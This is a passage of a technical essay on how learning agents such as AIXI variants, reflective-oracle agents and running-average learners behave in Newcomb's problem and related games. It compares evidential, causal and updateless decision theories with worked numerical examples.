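The policy-evidential rule values the first plan as highly as the third, but the agent couldn't carry out the first. Once it saw the million, it would prefer to take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Everitt and colleagues accept only time-consistent plans, meaning plans the agent would still want to follow at every later step. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look and then take one box.

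The best plan that either agent would carry out after looking is to take both boxes, so the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed, and the policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000. If the predictor foresees what the agent does after looking, $979,000 is the right figure, because the box will usually be empty when the agent looks. The action-evidential rule misses this because, in this model, looking is not by itself evidence about the box's contents.

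In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract makes one-boxing better whatever the box holds, so the predictor fills the box and the agent ends up with $700,000. The causal agent buys the contract because it values going without it at only $501,000. The evidential agents don't buy it because they expect to take one box anyway.

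Treating acts as evidence can also make an agent lose points. In the toxoplasmosis problem, half of all people have a parasite that takes away 10 points and makes them fond of cats. Petting a kitten is worth 1 point, and 80% of infected people do it, compared with 20% of healthy people. The evidential calculation gives −7 for petting and −2 for not petting. Petting does not cause the infection, so the causal calculation gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting. Everitt and colleagues judge decision rules by how much utility they bring, and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer.

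The two evidential rules lead to different choices in a sequential version of the problem. The agent can first give up 4 points to have a doctor remove the parasite. An agent that stays away from the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy, but meets one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Under the action-evidential rule, staying away and not petting a kitten has a value of −4.3, so the agent goes to the doctor. Under the policy-evidential rule, the same plan has a value of −3.5, so the agent stays away. According to the paper, the policy-evidential agent does this because it treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy.

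The arithmetic supports that explanation less than it seems to. In the model, an infected agent that meets no kitten still has a second move, which has no effect. The model gives this move only a 50% chance of matching the plan. This halves the weight of those cases, so the formula can count a meaningless move as evidence of good health. If the move always matched the plan, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

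### The three rules over many rounds

In the repeated Newcomb problem, the result depends on what the hidden state contains. If a 99% accurate predictor makes a new forecast every round, each box's contents are a new part of the hidden state. Both evidential agents then take one box in every round and average $990,000. The causal agent takes both and averages $11,000. It learns from the run of empty boxes to expect another, but it expects this equally whichever act it considers.

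If the predictor scans the agent's character once and fills every box according to that scan, opening the first box reveals the result, so later acts provide no further evidence. In a two-round game, both evidential agents take one box in the first round and both boxes in the second. This plan is worth $1,981,000 under the action-evidential rule but only $1,001,000 under the policy-evidential rule, because under the latter the plan to take both boxes in the second round is already evidence that the predictor classified the agent as a two-boxer.

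The causal agent's choice also depends on how the modeler represents the contents of the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal and action-evidential rules agree when there is only one possible hidden state, and that any model can be rewritten in that form without changing the probabilities of actions and percepts. If the rewritten model treats the contents as a chance result that follows the act, the causal agent takes one box. An agent that sees the contents only after acting gets the same data under the original and rewritten models, so it cannot learn from those data which one to use.

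### A universal prior over whole histories

An agent that must learn its model needs a prior over universes. Wyeth and Hutter took the most direct option and applied AIXI's preference for short programs to programs that generate the entire sequence of actions and percepts. Their agent, joint AIXI, plans with the resulting conditional probabilities. Each action it takes adds weight to the programs that predicted it, so the agent follows a form of action-evidential decision theory.

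When the agent also predicts its own actions, its prior may contain no program that generates them, which can make even a simple environment hard to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint prior never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next percept copying the action. AIXI's ordinary prior does learn this pattern, because it includes a short program that reads the action and copies it.

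The repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor has the same structure. The box is full exactly when the agent takes one box, so the percept is a copy of the action. Joint AIXI could therefore fail to learn how a perfect predictor behaves, but only if its choices follow a pattern that no computer could produce. If it took one box in every round, the history would be computable and joint AIXI would learn to predict it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that prevents it from learning.

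Rescaling the agent's probabilities solves part of the problem. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, including one with a perfect predictor, whatever actions it takes. It is still an open question whether this also works for environments that involve chance, such as one with a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

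### Programs that can ask about themselves

Reflective oracles offer a more thorough solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some number q, even if that other program also consults the oracle.

This seems to invite a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, here one half. It answers yes half of the time, so the program outputs 1 half of the time, which meets that condition. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist.

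In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) builds an agent from these parts. Its prior covers all programs with access to the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so its own behaviour is among its hypotheses, and it can learn to predict the history it produces. The setup can also include a Newcomb predictor, which can query the oracle for the probability that the agent takes one box. The oracle reveals probabilities, not the results of random draws, but the agent randomises only between acts it values equally, so the predictor can foresee the act in all other cases.

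Wyeth's agent plans only its next action and predicts the later ones. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth illustrates the advantage with a cleaning robot whose decisions go wrong in radioactive rooms. AIXI would plan each time to behave properly after entering such a room and would never learn that it won't, whereas an agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there.

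The disadvantage is that the agent may not trust itself. In an example called "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and swims well, but it could choose to drown once it is in the water. If it isn't sure what it will choose, it may never jump in.

Something similar can happen with the boxes. Take an agent that has always taken both and found the opaque box empty. Let w be the weight of the hypothesis that taking one box would fill it, let m be the number of rounds left, and let c be the probability that the agent expects to keep taking one box if a trial succeeds. The trial is worthwhile when:

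999,000w × (1 + c(m − 1)) > 1,000(1 − w)

For AIXI, which plans its later actions, c is 1, so a trial is worthwhile in a long enough game even if w is tiny. If the self-predicting agent expects to keep taking both boxes, c is 0, and a trial is worthwhile only if w exceeds 1 in 1,000, however long the game. A record of two-boxing therefore makes the agent less willing to try one-boxing and find out that it pays more.

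Wyeth hoped to prove that the agent would be nearly optimal if it were confident enough about its own future behaviour. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't usually take. He has not yet studied games between copies of the agent.

### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies such games. Its agents also hold a mixture of universes, which they update on their own actions as well as their percepts. The paper proves that there is a universal predictor for programs that use the predictor itself, as an alternative to reflective oracles. If an agent's prior treats its policy and the rest of the world as independent, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. A preference for short programs makes the two dependent. A universe with two unrelated policies of 20 bits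 each takes about 40 bits to describe, but a universe with the same policy twice takes only a little over 20, so its weight is up to a million times as large.

The paper introduces a new solution concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium, to describe where such agents end up. In it, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, which may include the belief that others will act as it does. Those beliefs must give the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. An embedded equilibrium allows cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, which a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept of game theory, rules out. In infinitely repeated games where players see each other's moves, the agents come arbitrarily close to an embedded equilibrium. The proof assumes that each agent gives positive weight to the true universe and positive probability to every finite history.

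The paper's main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The two agents are identical and care only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same set.

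Suppose that both have defected so far, and let m be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have produced this record. One policy explains the whole record if the players are copies, but two unrelated policies must each happen to produce it. The probability p that the other is a copy is therefore:

p = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Cooperating raises the chance that the other agent cooperates by p. This gains an agent 2p points on average but loses it 1 point, so the agents cooperate once p exceeds one half. If α is 20% and m falls from 1 to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 over three rounds of defection, p rises to 54%, and the agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if α is 5% and m never falls below 0.1, p stays below 35% and they defect forever.

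The same formula applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor might be running a copy of the agent. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 but raises the chance of a full box by p, which is worth $1,000,000p. The agent therefore takes one box when p is above 0.1%. With the same values of m and an α of only 0.05%, it would take both boxes in the first two rounds and one box from the third round on.

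These results depend heavily on the prior. Wyeth shows that, given a reflective oracle, a universal prior over joint histories differs by at most a constant factor from one that keeps policy and environment separate. He regards the choice between them as little more than an initial bias. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, however, a fourfold difference in α is enough to change the outcome from lasting cooperation to permanent defection. The example also assumes that the prior gives substantial weight to a separate hypothesis that the agents are exact copies.

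### When the other choice seems almost impossible

All the evidential agents calculate P(full | both) by dividing the probability of taking both boxes and finding a full one by the probability of taking both. If an agent is certain that it will take one box, this is zero divided by zero, so P(full | both) is undefined.

The proposals avoid this by keeping the agent slightly uncertain. Everitt and colleagues require every action to have positive probability in every hidden state. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires every finite history to have positive probability, and a single universe that behaves at random can ensure this. Wyeth's prior also meets this condition, but he leaves open what happens when an action's probability becomes very small.

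A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent has always taken one box and found it full. It gives 99.9% to hypothesis A, on which the predictor foresees even a lapse into two-boxing, and 0.1% to hypothesis B, on which the box is always full. The value of taking both depends on how likely each hypothesis makes a lapse:

| Chance of a lapse under A | Chance of a lapse under B | P(full given both) | Value of taking both |
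|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | $2,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 99.99% | $1,000,900 |

In the second row, taking both boxes would be so surprising under A that considering it shifts nearly all of the weight to B. Taking both boxes now seems better than the usual $1,000,000, so the agent does it. If A is true, the opaque box is empty. That refutes B, so the agent loses $999,000 only once.

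An agent that has always taken both boxes can make the opposite mistake and never discover it. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to a hypothesis under which the contents match its act and the agent takes one box with a probability of one in a billion. It assigns the remaining 0.1% to a hypothesis under which the box is always empty and the agent takes one box in 1 round out of 100. The agent then values one-boxing at about $100. With many rounds left, an agent that plans all its later acts would still try one-boxing, but a one-step planner that expects to keep taking both boxes would not.

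More rounds may not help. If the chance of a lapse halves every round under one hypothesis but shrinks only as 1/n² under another, where n is the round number, both hypotheses keep some weight forever. The agent's estimate for the act it never takes eventually comes almost entirely from the second hypothesis, however small its weight.

If the agent regularly lapsed into actions it usually avoids, it would get real data about them. Wyeth assumes that the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action, so the probability of each action never falls below a fixed minimum. Under this assumption, the agent's estimates become correct in the long run. In the repeated Newcomb problem, what the agent learns about two-boxing then depends on whether the predictor foresees the replacements, as it did for learners that explore at random.

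*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines the missing probabilities for a completely certain agent as the limit of a series of slightly uncertain models. More than one series can lead to the same certainty. In one, two-boxing is rare and always comes with an empty box, so it is worth $1,000 and the agent is right to take one box. In another, the rare two-boxing always comes with a full box, so it is worth $1,001,000. Both series end in a model in which the agent takes one box and finds the million. An agent that has only ever done so has no data to choose between them.

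In the paper's objective version of the equilibrium, something outside the agent, either a designer or a natural process, determines how the other agents would have differed if this agent had acted differently. For example, all of them might have to share the same parameters. In Newcomb's problem, this means specifying what the predictor would have done if the agent had taken both boxes, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

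## Is a learner that takes one box a causal or an evidential reasoner?

A learner that comes to take one box does what EDT recommends, but in the discussion of Finnveden's 2019 post, Kosoy said that reinforcement learning looks like CDT. Finnveden wasn't sure what she meant, since he expected learners without a world model to acquire EDT's policy. Kosoy explained that she was describing the form of the agent's model. In it, past actions and observations influence what the agent observes next, but there is "no causal origin to the actions", which the agent sets to whatever it wants.

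Kosoy's claim is about the model and Finnveden's is about the policy, so both can be true. EDT's formula E[U | a] and CDT's formula E[U | do(a)] can differ only if the model contains something that influences both the act and the payoff, such as the agent's character. If nothing in the model influences the act, do(a) has no causal links to remove, so the formulas agree. With a predictor that is right about the act 90% of the time, both then give $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The running-average learner pays in XOR blackmail, which Finnveden can call evidential reasoning and Kosoy can call causal reasoning by an agent that has learned that paying keeps termites away.

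The labels "causal" and "evidential" start to matter when the model also includes what produces the agent's actions, or when someone with such a model computes the rewards.

### When an overseer computes the reward

Two decision theories are at work in the approval-directed agents of Oesterheld's 2019 paper, which try to maximise an overseer's score. The agent uses one to find the act with the best score, and the overseer uses one to estimate how much good the act did. The table shows what the agent does in Newcomb's problem when the two theories conflict:

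| What the overseer goes by | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money the agent won | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| The agent's act alone | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

If the overseer sees the money, learning the act adds nothing to her estimate, so both formulas give the same score. The agent's own decision theory then determines how it relates its act to the money. If the overseer sees only the act, the act directly causes the score. Causal and evidential agents then expect the same score for each act, so the overseer's formula determines which act they choose.

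An overseer who accepts causal decision theory and sees only the agent's act agrees that EDT's formula gives the best estimate of the agent's winnings once it has acted. But if she rewards the agent according to accurate estimates, she trains it to take one box. To teach it her own theory, she has to give rewards that she knows are inaccurate. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such questions to the overseer should have her assign the reward before she observes the results, although less accurate rewards may slow down learning.

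The running-average learner gets its rewards from the boxes, so its own way of valuing acts decides, and its averages estimate E[U | a].

### Does a learner's own choice count as an intervention?

The "do" in CDT's formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models. Arrows in a causal graph run from causes to effects, and intervening on a variable removes all the arrows that point into it. Scientists do the same when they assign treatments by coin toss. The coin replaces the patient's and the doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment, and it can affect the patient's health only through the treatment.

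A learner that explores at random seems to run a randomised experiment on itself, but whether this measures a causal effect depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, the random draw affects only the act, and the learner's average payoffs correctly show that taking the second box adds $1,000. If the predictor foresees the draw, the draw affects both the act and the contents of the opaque box. The averages then measure a correlation, because the draw is a common cause of the kind that randomising was supposed to remove.

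To discover the physical causes in that case, the learner needs help from outside. Suppose that a bystander takes over the choice in one round out of 100, picks an act at random after the predictor has filled the box, and afterwards tells the learner which rounds these were. The predictor is right about 99% of the learner's own choices but can't foresee the takeovers. A learner that usually takes one box and sometimes explores would record these averages:

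| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's own choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Bystander's choice, when the learner would have taken one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The upper row accurately estimates E[U | a], and the lower row accurately estimates E[U | do(a)]. The learner has now learned that taking the second box doesn't empty the first, but it still has to decide which row to use for its own choices.

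A learner that used only the bystander's rounds would take both boxes. The predictor would foresee this, and the learner would earn about $11,000 in each of its own rounds. The bystander's rounds would then average about $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so they would give the learner no reason to reconsider. Kosoy later asked what kind of learner would be causal if reinforcement learners are evidential, and this learner is one answer. She pointed out that the standard methods for inferring causes assume that one can intervene on any variable, which she considers unjustified. A learner alone with the boxes and a predictor of its acts has no bystander's rounds to learn from.

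### What the agent knows about its own choice

Learners that take both boxes are just as hard to classify. Hoang shows this by splitting an agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which picks the act. The epistemic system also forms beliefs about what the decision system will do, and it values each act a by the expected utility given that act, E[U | a].

Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box. The predictor has all of the agent's data and possibly more. It works out its own probability ω that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability ω. The agent doesn't know ω, and σ² is the variance of ω according to the agent's beliefs. Hoang derives:

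P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between the two is σ²/(p(1 − p)). One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when $1,000,000 times this difference is at least $1,000.

Suppose that the agent considers both acts equally likely and expects the predictor's ω to be either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability. Then the variance σ² is 0.01, and the box is full with probability 52% after one-boxing and 48% after two-boxing. The expected payoff is $520,000 for one-boxing and $481,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing can pay more even when the predictor is only slightly better informed than the agent.

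If the predictor knows no more than the agent, σ² is zero and an evidential reasoner takes both boxes. This applies to a learner that knows its own exploration rate and faces a predictor that predicts only its policy. CDT and EDT both recommend two boxes here, so the learner's two-boxing doesn't show that it reasons causally. Hoang's threshold also matches the one for predictors that foresee only some of the learner's random draws. If the predictor foresees a share s of the acts and predicts the rest from the policy, σ²/(p(1 − p)) equals s. In the usual version, foreseeing one act in a thousand is therefore enough to make one-boxing and two-boxing tie.

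Hoang's impossibility theorem is about a harder game with n boxes. A predictor puts the prize in the first box that the agent believes it has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. There is always such a box, because the n probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the agent assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three boxes, the prize is in the second.

The agent knows its own probabilities and the predictor's rule, so it knows the prize is in the second box. Yet it expects a 70% chance of missing the prize. If it resolved to take the second box and became confident that it would, its probability for that box would rise above one third, and the prize would be in another box.

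The same box is best under both CDT and EDT in this game, so the theorem doesn't support one over the other. Hoang concludes that choosing the act with the highest expected reward is a property that an agent's choices have only in some problems, not a procedure that the agent can always carry out.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because its framework doesn't let rewards depend on its beliefs about its own choice. Hoang grants that critics find this restriction unrealistic, since an agent is part of the world and other parts of the world could study it. The restriction holds because AIXI's model takes actions as given, which is also why Kosoy called reinforcement learning causal.

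### Which variables and arrows the model contains

The simplest models of Newcomb's problem contain only the choice and the prediction. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford describe two players, Fearful and Realist, who model the relationship between these differently. Fearful thinks the predictor fixes how the prediction depends on the choice, and the player is free to set the probability of each choice. Realist thinks the predictor fixes the probability of each prediction, and the player's choice is independent of it. Fearful takes one box and Realist takes both. Wolpert and Benford prove that if the player randomises and the predictor does better than chance in the way Fearful supposes, the two models contradict each other.

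A learner can test Realist's model against Fearful's by randomising its choices. The data contradict Realist's model if the box's contents correlate with those choices, and Fearful's if they don't. If the learner always makes the same choice, its data fit both models.

MacDermott and colleagues extend a causal graph with variables for the rules that produce the choice and the prediction, and call the result a mechanised causal graph. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both its decision and how the predictor forecasts. No arrow directly connects the decision and the prediction, but together they determine the payoff.

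The theories differ in what they do with this graph:

- EDT conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from the rule, so the decision gives no evidence about the prediction.
- Updateless CDT intervenes on the rule. Changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so this theory takes one box.

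Updateless CDT is causal in every sense used in Pearl's theory. An agent that follows it chooses the best rule without first taking its observations into account, so it takes one box even when the boxes are transparent. The usual claim that causal reasoners take both boxes is therefore true only of those who treat the single decision as what they control.

A learner that compares whole policies over stretches of rounds is experimenting on its own decision rule. When it switches to one-boxing more often, a predictor of its policy fills the box more often as a result, so a learner that settles on one box this way has made no mistake about causes. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which someone randomly assigns decision rules to agents to learn the model that updateless CDT needs.

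FDT also intervenes on the rule, but with a different notion of causation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with identical source code, changing how one's own copy runs has no physical effect on the opponent's copy, so updateless CDT defects. FDT evaluates what would happen if the same code gave a different output everywhere, and so cooperates. According to MacDermott and colleagues, nobody can yet say how an agent could discover such logical effects by observation or experiment, even in principle. They suggest that updateless EDT would probably work as a substitute, since it needs only correlations between decision rules and payoffs.

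Arvid Sjölander, in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks how strong the arrow to the prediction is. His model has a variable for the decision theory that each person follows, and he judges a theory by what people would earn on average if a policy-maker could make everybody follow it. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everybody followed CDT instead of EDT. If EDT's followers take one box and CDT's take both, CDT's followers earn more when:

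1,000 > 1,000,000Δ, or Δ < 0.001

If the predictor uses only age and education, changing people's decision theory doesn't change the predictions. Δ is then zero, and CDT's followers earn $1,000 more each. If the predictor can tell how people reason from their eye movements or neural activity, Δ may be close to 1, and EDT's followers earn nearly $999,000 more each. Sjölander leaves repeated decisions to future work, but a learner makes a very similar comparison when it tries out different policies.

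### A reward for a false belief?

A causal theorist can accept all of these models and still deny that a learner's one-boxing is evidence about rational choice. The learner that tracks the average payoff of each act behaves as if taking one box caused the money to be in it. If that were true, CDT would recommend one-boxing, so the learner acts as a causal reasoner with a false belief about causes would.

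The money the learner wins doesn't show that the belief is harmless. Every time it takes one box and finds the million, it leaves $1,000 of the available $1,001,000 behind. Over 10,000 such rounds, it leaves $10 million. The predictor pays the learner for predictably taking one box, but people can be paid for many things that aren't rational. If someone gave a million dollars to everyone who forecast rain on dry days, the people who got rich would still be bad forecasters.

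Oesterheld's results strengthen this reply. The same learner would learn to take both boxes if an overseer who reasons causally computed its rewards from its acts. Training produces whatever behaviour the rewards favour, so we can't infer from its outcome which rewards an agent should have been given, or whether the agent's choice was rational.

This is a good reason not to treat the learner's one-boxing as proof of EDT, but a weaker reason to think the learner should start taking both boxes. Its belief makes the right predictions about the rounds it actually plays, though it is wrong about what would happen if somebody interfered with its choice. If the learner corrected the belief and followed CDT against the 90% predictor, its average would fall from $900,000 to $101,000 a round. A causal theorist has to say that the learner would then be choosing better while earning less, and many do.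 The comparison with the forecasters is also poor in one respect, because we can check a forecast against the weather, but causal and evidential theorists disagree about the standard for a rational choice.

### Does CDT answer correctly once the predictor is concrete?

The statistician Radford Neal argues in *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026) that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they don't picture how the predictor works. He thinks that once they do, CDT always gives the right answer. If so, supporters of CDT don't have to defend low earnings.

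A realistic predictor could sort people into categories by traits such as birthplace or brain volume, and measure how often the members of each category take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in category A, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in category B, where 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in B and for a random 13.9% of people in A. It then correctly predicts about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box. Neal argues that the rational choice is still to take both, because nothing people decide while deliberating can change their category.

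Neal points out that people who know their category and how the predictor treats it have no Newcomb problem. Their choice gives them no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

Neal's conditions exclude repeated play and, in the standard problem, participants that are computer programs. But we can work out what a learner would do if such a predictor put it in a fixed category and played many rounds with it:

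| Source of the averages | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Records of everybody who has played | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| The learner's own rounds, in category A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| The learner's own rounds, in category B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The running-average learner learns from its own rounds to take both boxes, as Neal recommends. A learner that relied on other people's records would take one box and lose $1,000 a round. In this case, the causal theorist can point to a false belief that costs the believer money, and a learner can discover the mistake from its own experience.

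Neal thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, someone choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the real box to be full or empty. Suppose they consider both possibilities equally likely and care only about what the real participant wins. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability one half and loses $1,000 with probability one half, so CDT recommends it by an expected margin of $499,500. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best.

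The running-average learner takes both boxes against the predictor that uses categories and one box against the predictor that simulates it. Neal's version of CDT recommends the same choices, but its case for taking one box depends on the agent being unsure whether it is the original or the copy. A predictor can simulate the learner just by comparing its two stored averages and knowing the next random number, and a program that stores only two numbers can't represent that uncertainty. Without it, CDT recommends taking both boxes, but the learner still takes one. Neal's argument may therefore resolve the conflict for people who could be simulations, but not for simple software.

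### Can learning a model be separated from deciding with it?

Such cases are relevant to Kosoy's broader complaint that philosophers treat learning a model and deciding with it as separate problems. For its model, EDT needs a probability distribution, CDT needs a network of physical causes, and FDT needs a network that includes logical causes as well. Demski very much agreed with her that the two problems should be treated together.

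Several results support her. The bystander's rounds are useful to a learner trying to follow CDT, but a learner that follows EDT can ignore them, so the choice of decision theory affects what the agent has to learn. The agent's choices also affect what it can learn, since an agent that never varies its choice can't tell Fearful's model from Realist's. Sjölander also notices that EDT's followers base their acts on a model of how payoffs go with acts in their population, but those payoffs aren't settled until everybody has acted, so the model helps bring about the facts that make it correct.

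Chris Leong, another participant in the discussion, replied that someone can use a model that assumes such a separation without believing in it. For example, calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but people can use its formula for the volume of a sphere without believing that space really is, because the formula only has to work as an approximation.

How well this defence works depends on the size of the error. An agent facing Neal's predictor with fixed categories can safely estimate how often its box is full and then decide separately. This procedure fails badly if the predictor predicts the agent's policy. An agent that has always taken one box concludes from its full boxes that taking both will pay $1,001,000, but after switching it gets $1,000 a round. The approximation is then off by a factor of about a thousand, which makes it useless, and the agent could not have detected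 the error from its estimate.

Leong's defence still works if the agent's model includes its policy, meaning its probability of taking one box. The agent can first learn how its average payoff depends on that probability and then choose the best value in a separate step, and it will choose to take one box every time. A philosopher describing the problem can state that the policy belongs in the model, but a learner has to find this out by trying different policies, so it must make decisions before it has the model that was supposed to guide them.
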